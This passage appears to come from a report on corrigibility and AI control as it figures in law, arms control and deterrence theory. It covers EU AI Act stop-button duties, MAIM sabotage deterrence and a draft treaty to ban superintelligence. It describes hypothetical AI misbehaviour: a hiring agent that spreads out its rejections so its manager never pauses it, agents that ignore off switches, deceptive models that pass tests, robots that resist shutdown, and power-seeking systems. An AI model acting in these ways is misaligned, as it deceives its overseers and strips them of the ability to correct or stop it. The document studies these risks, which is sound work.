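Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives people such a power over high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The category includes many systems that screen job applicants and some safety components of products such as lifts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to monitor a system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system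 "in a safe state". The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves it mainly to separate product law. Factory robots, the most obvious candidates for a stop button, will therefore be covered by machinery law, which has long had rules on emergency stops.

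The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management. Engineers still have no harmonised European standard specifying what a stop button for an AI system must do. The phrase "in a safe state" raises a question that Soares and colleagues also asked. If an agent is running heavy machinery when somebody presses the button, freezing everything at once might endanger people nearby. If the agent must first take apart what it was building, parts of the agent may have to keep running for days.

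Druzin and colleagues note that the Act requires a means of safe deactivation but call its practical effectiveness debatable. Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to screen job applicants. Testers in the maker's laboratory press the stop button two hundred times, and the agent stops each time. At the bank, the agent learns that the personnel manager pauses it whenever the weekly report shows a sudden rise in rejections. It starts spreading the rejections evenly across the reports, so the manager no longer has a reason to press the button, even though it still works.

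A lawyer could argue that this agent breaches Article 14, because the manager cannot "effectively" oversee a system that misleads her. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. On this reading, the law already requires some corrigibility. But the duty falls on the agent's maker, who must meet it before selling the agent and may not have known how it would behave at the bank. No court can test the argument until the duty applies.

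Article 14 also deals with a problem that the definition of corrigibility leaves out. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The AI researchers' models assume that the operator is paying attention, but even a perfectly corrigible agent is unsafe if the only person who could correct it approves everything it suggests.

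The article's scope fits the researchers' concern less well. They worry most about the most capable general-purpose models, but a model does not become high-risk under the Act just by being capable. An agent that runs a company's accounts could be far more able to resist shutdown than a program that ranks job applications, yet Article 14 might apply only to the program.

### Deactivating a weapon

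The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons still had a comparable clause at the start of the September 2026 session. Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the components of human control and judgment, along with assurances that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters.

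The clause on deactivation probably survived, since neither Human Rights Watch nor the Washington Post listed it among that week's late deletions. Their lists may be incomplete, and even if the clause survived, it would not bind anyone yet.

"Neutralize" is broad enough to include destroying a weapon. A navy could neutralize its own drifting mine by blowing it up, even if the mine could not accept a shutdown command. This is reasonable for existing weapons, which do not try to prevent their own shutdown. An enemy might also jam the signal for a remote off switch or learn to send it, so commanders may prefer a timer that disables the weapon after an hour, which the December draft allowed. A timer limits the damage a weapon can do, but it does not let anyone correct the weapon during that hour.

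### What lawyers write instead of "corrigibility"

The word "corrigibility" seems rare in law and international relations. It does not appear in Article 14, the EU Code of Practice or the Human Rights Watch statement. Druzin and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Why can't we just unplug it?" Chin and colleagues do use the word, but for software that is merely slow and expensive to change. Lawyers and diplomats more often write about overseeing, overriding, stopping or deactivating a system.

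These verbs describe what people can do, and engineers can usually meet the requirement by adding a device or giving an operator more authority. Corrigibility describes how the system is disposed to respond when people use either. The table compares the four parts of Soares and colleagues' definition with the closest legal provisions.

| A corrigible system... | Article 14 | Geneva clauses listed by Human Rights Watch |
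|---|---|---|
| accepts shutdown and changes | People can stop it and reverse its output | People can deactivate or neutralise it |
| does not deceive or manipulate | People can monitor it and interpret its output | A human can assess compliance with the law |
| repairs broken safety measures or reports them | People can detect malfunctions | No counterpart |
| keeps itself and its successors correctable | No counterpart | Only a human can change its targets and mission |

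The legal texts best match the first part of corrigibility and are weakest on the last, where utility indifference also failed. A company could fit an agent with a stop button and satisfy an inspector even if the agent had written smaller programs that ignored the button.

The texts also differ on who may correct the system. Soares and colleagues wrote about correction by its programmers. Article 14 gives this power to people who oversee the system for the organisation using it, and the Geneva text refers to a responsible chain of command. An agent could accept correction from its programmers and still ignore the personnel manager of the bank using it.

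### Obedience and the freedom not to shoot

Scholars of war use an older word, "obedient", for a machine that does as it is told, and they do not always mean it as praise. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They still object to them, because the law permits soldiers to attack a legitimate target but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot.

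One of their examples comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have fired but didn't, partly because a man in that position looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". An autonomous weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have shot the man without breaking any rule.

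Shany and Shereshevsky use "obey" to describe a machine following its program to the end, when nobody can have second thoughts. They fear that such machines would use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target, whereas human armies use only some of it. They also argue that people on a battlefield need to believe that the outcome is still open. In their view, Orwell's choice would have had value even if he had made it on a whim.

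The first argument is more convincing than the second. A programmed rule can save a wounded soldier's life just as a human impulse can, and impulses also lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their case would be weaker if engineers could build machines that held back where the law allowed them to fire. They reply that such mercy would still be scripted, and that states show little sign of planning to build such machines. They also accept that a very large reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection.

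Their criticism of obedience is compatible with corrigibility, because they object to a weapon obeying a program written before the battle. They hold that meaningful human control requires a human operator who can intervene in the targeting decision during an engagement. A corrigible weapon would make this easier, since the operator could stop it on noticing the man's trousers. But corrigibility would be of little use if the weapon chose and attacked its targets faster than the operator could look at them.

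### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Soldiers also have a duty to disobey some orders. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as a defence. This seems to be a reason not to build machines that always accept human direction.

Distinguishing orders to act from orders to stop resolves much of the conflict. A corrigible system must let people alter it or turn it off, but it need not carry out every instruction. If a commander orders an armed robot to fire on prisoners, the robot could refuse and then let him switch it off, just as a human soldier can refuse to shoot and still hand over his rifle. Advocates of law-following AI could therefore have it refuse unlawful orders and still keep the off switch.

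Changing the robot is a harder case. After it refuses, the commander could have a technician delete the rule that made it refuse and send it back to the prisoners the next morning. A fully corrigible robot would allow this. The commander could not edit a human soldier's conscience this way. He would have to find another soldier willing to shoot, or perhaps a whole firing squad, and each of them could refuse.

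Shutting down a robot can also be a crime, for example if a commander switches off a robot guarding prisoners so that an angry crowd can reach them. A human guard should stay at his post even if the commander orders him to leave, but a fully corrigible robot would shut down, and the prisoners might die.

The duty to disobey therefore counts against full corrigibility in some cases. But a robot that resisted shutdown whenever it judged an order unlawful would need legal judgment that nobody yet knows how to verify. A robot that had misunderstood the situation, or that enemy hackers had taken over, would also resist, and the people trying to stop it might not be able to tell this from a justified refusal. The gardening robot shows how this could go wrong even with good intentions, since it stops deferring to its owner once it is more confident in its own judgment than in the owner's.

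For now, it seems safer to keep the robot corrigible and make it harder for one person to misuse its corrigibility. An army could require a second officer, outside the commander's authority, to approve any change to the rules on refusing orders. It could also keep a record of shutdowns that the commander cannot delete, so that a court could later hold him responsible for the prisoners' deaths. Article 14 already requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and border control.

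## Misaligned AI in theories of deterrence and war

Some writers on war treat misalignment, a fault in a machine, as a reason for one state to threaten another. If a rival government loses control of a very capable system, the harm may reach other countries. An army can require two officers to approve any change to its own robots, but it can't impose that rule on another country's AI.

The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every task). If every state expects this, none may dare to start such a project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI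 Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation where a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation.

### Two reasons to sabotage a rival

Under MAIM, governments spy on each other's AI laboratories. A government that sees a rival running a dangerous project can climb an "escalation ladder" that starts with secretly corrupting a training run and moves up to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to put data centres far from cities.

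The clearest trigger in Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors with hardly any human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* gives two reasons to fear this. A state with superintelligence might dominate its rivals by inventing weapons that defeat their nuclear deterrents. Or it might lose control of the system, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

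The fear that a government will use superintelligence to dominate other states and the fear that it will lose control of the system depend on opposite assumptions. Domination is possible only if the system does what the government wants, whereas loss of control means that it doesn't. Other states therefore have a reason to attack even if they don't know whether the system is aligned.

Better alignment might therefore not calm the rivalry. If American engineers could prove that their system would always obey Washington, Beijing would worry less about an accident but more about domination. The two fears also call for different remedies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recommend sharing solutions to alignment, because no state gains when a rival loses control. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union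 about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a solution to alignment would also make superintelligence a more dependable weapon, so a government that mainly feared domination might keep the solution secret.

MAIM in effect gives each government an off switch for its rival's project. Soares and colleagues showed why a machine might disable its off switch, and a government has a similar reason to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting them would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind, and would confirm the government's hostile intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore asks states to avoid hardening their projects too much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that, as a result, security must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups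 but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work.

Two of Rendall's co-authors had already discussed deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They considered it promising because it slows both sides, but warned that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival's project succeeds, rather than striking back after an attack as it would under MAD. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks what made MAD work, such as a red line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't have to meet the conditions for MAD. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which depended on neither retaliation nor a secure second strike. They hope only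 that MAIM will hold for some years, until states agree on something more stable.

This answers the objection but makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring. A state that follows MAD can wait until somebody attacks it, while MAIM requires it to act on intelligence that may be wrong.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its AI project, roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80 percent of the time. Giving in is worth 0, but carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a defiant state must also pay to protect the project. If protection costs 30, carrying on is worth −10 and the threat works. But if success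 is worth 1,000, carrying on is worth 170, so the threat fails. The higher value fits Hendrycks and Khoja's argument better, since they think superintelligence could bring total geopolitical power.

David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. Sabotage is a form of denial, but he expects it only to cause delays, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, but both continue. Stopping a determined rival would probably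 require punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think delays are still useful. A state could reserve its most severe threats for the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and so push its rival towards safer ones.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. This is true only if China is willing to attack and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries advance slowly together under the continuing threat. Abecassis asks why, if the prediction is right, states aren't already threatening AI projects with anything beyond export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as national security officials understand what superintelligence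 could do.

### What a rival can observe

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could judge each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones.

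Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until China had won. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first. Spying on a rival to check its progress could raise tensions too, since the same spies could steal its methods.

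Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race, which would be just as hard to observe without MAIM. They want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond unless it can see that its rival has crossed a red line, and it needs the inspections to see that.

The red line may be hard to locate because laboratories can automate their research a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think this automation may already have begun, given how much AI coding agents contribute to AI engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested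 the threat. But a power grid failure is obvious, while a laboratory could pass from assisted to fully automated research without any outward sign. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders could monitor more easily.

Misalignment is even harder to observe than automation. A model's developers may not know what it would do outside their tests, and foreign spies are unlikely to know more. MAIM therefore uses recursion as a stand-in for misalignment, much as the EU Code of Practice uses capability. A state might attack a recursion that would have produced an aligned system, or ignore a misaligned system that people had built by ordinary methods. Sabotage could also leave a rival with a misaligned model instead of no model, if it corrupted a training run and nobody noticed.

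### An illustrative race between two states

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a state would do better to stay out of a race with another state. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. A catastrophe is worth -1,000 to each state, whoever caused it, and leaves no winner.

Suppose the rival is already racing and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1. If the second state joins, both hurry and the probability rises to 0.2:

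race: 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160

hold back: −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

The second state should hold back. But if joining leaves the probability at 0.1, racing is better:

race: 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

hold back: −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

The choice changes when joining would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 0.14. The table adds what happens if the rival holds back.

| A state's choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
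|---|---|---|
| Race, if a second racer doubles the risk | −160 | −10 |
| Race, if a second racer adds no risk | −55 | −10 |
| Hold back | −100 | 0 |

When a second racer adds no risk, both states do best if neither races, but each should race if it expects the other to. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer threatens another, which responds in kind. With these numbers, a government should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 18 percent likely to be racing.

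Beliefs about a rival can start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China being in such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep repeating this story.

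So far, the model has included no penalty for losing the race. If the winner would dominate the loser, and being dominated has a payoff of −200, racing yields −240 and holding back yields −280, even though a second racer doubles the risk of catastrophe. Racing becomes the better choice once the penalty for being dominated exceeds 120, although the penalty for a catastrophe is 1,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of this reasoning, recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of coming second.

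In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. In the model, fear of domination makes racing more attractive, but it would also give the rival a stronger reason to attack, an effect the table leaves out.

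### What the model leaves out about alignment

In the model, misalignment is a random event with a known probability. Whether a second state adds to the risk by joining the race depends partly on why alignment fails. Suppose each project has a 0.1 chance of producing a catastrophic system. If the projects fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the second state should stay out. If both use the same training method and it has one hidden flaw, they fail together or not at all, so the chance remains 0.1 and the second state should race. A government that wanted to use the model would first have to settle the technical question of whether the projects would fail for the same reason.

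The odds also depend on what the racers do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time and money for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

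In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams racing to build AI each decide how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. This is a problem for MAIM, which needs rivals to watch each other closely.

An AI race also differs from a lottery because the participants might not learn the result. A deceptive system might behave well for years, so a government could believe it had won the race when it had already lost control. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success would make governments complacent, as they think the long absence of nuclear war has done.

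Most race models also end when somebody wins. Researchers at RAND point out that AI incidents can spread through infrastructure, supply chains and information systems. A country that lost the race but recovered better from such incidents might then overtake the winner.

### The alignment problem in international relations

Rendall and colleagues wrote for scholars of international relations, and they use "alignment" in its technical sense rather than to mean alignment between states. They discuss badly specified goals and models that detect when they are being tested, and they treat loss of control as a separate danger that misalignment can cause.

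Theories of deterrence and war still rarely consider misaligned AI. Some scholars who do consider it note that their field has focused overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which works only in specific domains. Many of the works they cite on misalignment come from philosophy and computer science journals, and others are blog posts.

Rendall and colleagues extend theories about states to include AI systems. Neorealists, an influential school in international relations, argue that states seek power because no world government protects them. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but a system that escaped control might put itself at the top. People and the system could also face a security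 dilemma. People might fear that the system was about to take over, and the system might expect them to shut it down, so both could have a reason to strike first.

Comparing AI systems to states helps show what an uncontrolled system might do, but it doesn't show that any particular system seeks power. A state's need for security comes from its position among other states, whereas an AI system's goals depend on its training, so theories from political science cannot settle whether it seeks power.

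James Fearon contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume published with RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against one. They respond that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

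Rendall and colleagues also doubt that governments would fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If leaders do dismiss superintelligence, war is less likely for now, but MAIM is also a weaker deterrent.

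Several RAND researchers propose relying less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. They aim neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. If the United States could survive coming second, it would have less reason to race or attack. Resilience would also help after many accidents, but less against a system that resists repair.

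### Smaller wars and hasty deployment

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) test researchers' assumption that other wars, such as civil and proxy wars, are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than war between great powers. Their alternative hypothesis is that the difference is less than tenfold. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946.

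| Hypothesis: smaller wars increase... | Main reasons | Strength of the case, according to Kempkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the likelihood of war between great powers | Great powers back opposite sides, relations deteriorate, and armies test AI weapons | Strongest evidence |
| expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Fighters pass on skills, and AI helps with planning and coordination | Likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
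| expected harm from loss of control | Hasty deployment, wider powers for AI and weaker oversight | Most speculative, with no attempt to quantify it |

Even the more confident ratings cover only whether a risk increases, not by how much. Kempkey and colleagues did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they cannot say whether the difference is really less than tenfold.

An invented case can illustrate the three parts of their hypothesis about loss of control. A government in the sixth year of a civil war needs to get fuel to its troops, and an AI agent can plan convoys faster than its officers can. Testing the agent properly would take four months, but the army starts using it after two weeks. Most of the supply officers have gone to the front, and the army soon lets the agent send lorries without human approval. The agent counts the litres that leave the depot but not those that arrive,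 so it keeps sending convoys down a short road where rebels seize the fuel.

The pressure of war has led the army to deploy a misaligned agent, give it wider powers and reduce the chance that anyone notices. Kempkey and colleagues add that outsiders may struggle to observe such a failure, trace it to AI or enter the war zone to stop it. AI systems from several armies could also interact in ways that none of their operators predicted.

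They use "misalignment" roughly as AI researchers do, since their misaligned systems have objectives that "fail to reflect the intended human constraints". Their definition of loss of control is looser than the one in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which they cite. It covers systems with substantial autonomy whose objectives operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override, whereas the report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The fuel agent might meet the looser definition until somebody checked the road, but it would not meet the report's if an officer could turn it off.

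Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons why the effect might be small or even reversed. Commanders may distrust unpredictable systems most when a mistake could lose the war. AI might improve a weak government's record-keeping instead of replacing its officials, and satellite images could expose failures that the army misses. The hypothesis also requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to escape control, perhaps by downloading open-weight models. Finally, war adds pressure to deploy misaligned systems only if alignment delays deployment or reduces capability, and Kempkey and colleagues list whether it does among their main uncertainties.

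## Treaties on advanced AI and what inspectors could verify

Governments that cannot see inside each other's AI laboratories might still agree to be careful if each can check that the other complies. The United States and China have made one such commitment, a single sentence about nuclear weapons. Researchers have drafted a much longer agreement, under which both countries would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Neither text requires AI systems to be aligned, and the longer one omits this requirement mainly because inspectors could not verify alignment.

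### One sentence about nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). A White House transcript records Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, telling reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. A Lowy Institute analysis described it as the one notable development in an American summary that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. The summary also uses "alignment", but in the sense of state alignment, to describe America's relations with its "partners and allies".

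The Chinese account, which Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency Xinhua, contains nearly the same promise and uses *kòngzhì* (控制), the ordinary word for control, but the surrounding sentences differ. In the American version, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI, improve its safety, and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Xinhua's account includes only the more positive aims of international cooperation and AI that benefits everyone.

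Both versions limit the promise to the decision itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall a case that shows what this leaves out. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to alert his superiors, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace him with software and still keep the Lima promise as long as a person gave the final order, even if that person had only minutes to decide and was acting on a false warning.

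Two months before Lima, a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a broader pledge, also non-binding. It called for human control and involvement in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, which would more plausibly cover a job like Petrov's. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted it and that China did not. Beijing may have found the Lima sentence easier to accept because its wording was narrower, but neither government has given that as the reason.

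### Two meanings of "controllable"

Chinese policy documents on AI often use a related word, *kěkòng* (可控), which means "controllable". In 2021, a government expert committee issued ethical norms that require AI to be controllable and trustworthy. Under these norms, people must be able to stop a system at any time, which is close to what AI researchers mean by control.

In Chinese industrial policy, *kěkòng* (可控, "controllable") usually appears in the phrase *zìzhǔ kěkòng* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"), which describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with. Xi used both senses of the word in a speech to the Politburo in April 2025. He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and China to build an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software. A third phrase, *ānquán kěkòng* (安全可控), could have either sense because *ānquán* means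 both "safe" and "secure". When China's banking regulator required "secure and controllable" technology in 2014, foreign companies feared that only Chinese technology would qualify.

A treaty could easily bring the two senses into conflict. If it required every large data centre to have a switch that let an international body turn off the chips, AI in China would become more controllable in the ethical norms' sense but less controllable in the industrial policy sense, because foreigners could shut it down. The Lima sentence avoids this conflict because it refers only to human control. It doesn't specify which humans, but nobody expected the United States and China to make launch decisions jointly.

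### From Lima to Shenzhen

Xi returned to the subject at the White House on 24 September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards for AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If diplomats use "super intelligence" for AI in general, a promise not to build it could refer to a machine that does not exist or to an ordinary chatbot. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but continuing competition.

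Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Bessent refers to decisions that "SI" makes, presumably the new abbreviation.

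Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima sentence but sets a weaker requirement for each, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. This was true of the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The day after Bessent spoke, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended without a commitment to binding rules.

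### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a binding agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. MIRI researchers led the early work on making agents accept an off switch. The draft would instead stop companies from building the most dangerous agents and let governments disable the chips.

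The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, with a technical body beneath it. Members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close a given project is to that point, most of the articles deal with quantities that inspectors can measure, mainly the number of computing operations used to train a model.

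| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict because the draft bans training a model with more than a tenth of the computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly three times the draft's limit. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so the draft aims only to prevent anyone from making them much more capable, not to stop people using them.

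Other articles cover the chips. Anyone with computing power greater than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility under monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and training might use half of that:

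16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

Cheating would be possible but slow on a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring, which at this rate would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, although they call banning research "normally a bad idea". They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without telling the inspectors. The draft therefore forbids members to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though it allows work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

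### Why the draft limits chips and not misalignment

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they think developers will not solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Their draft agreement requires governments to limit computing power and research, but not to align their models. They list progress on alignment among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but explain that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A rule based on alignment would be even harder to apply, because developers cannot read a model's goals from the billions or trillions of numbers set during training, and a deceptive model might pass every test that inspectors gave it. Chips, by contrast, are expensive, specialised objects that come from a handful of factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent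 of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

"Control" in the draft therefore has its arms control meaning. A company that proved its next large model would be perfectly corrigible would still break the agreement by training it without an exemption, while another company could train a small model with terrible goals and break no rule. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect small models to be harmless, but a government's compliance is not evidence that its AI systems are aligned.

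### What outsiders can check

The table summarises what Scher and colleagues consider feasible. The last row adds the judgement of Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory.

| Question | Main evidence | How well outsiders could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the largest data centres? | Size, power use, satellite images | Well, above about 10,000 chips |
| Where are the small clusters? | Sales records, police work, informants | Unclear at 1,000 chips, poorly below 100 |
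| Where do new chips go? | Inspectors at a few factories | Well |
| Are declared chips training a new model or running an old one? | Inspectors on site, network speeds, repeating the declared work | Fairly well, but not yet from a distance |
| Are scientists doing banned research? | Interviews, informants, job records | Partly |
| What is an existing model being used for? | Monitoring of its inputs and outputs | Uncertain |
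| Would a model escalate a war or disobey its operators? | Tests and study of its internal workings | No accepted method |

Network speeds are useful to inspectors because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors allow only slow cables between chips, the operator can still serve customers but cannot easily train a large model.

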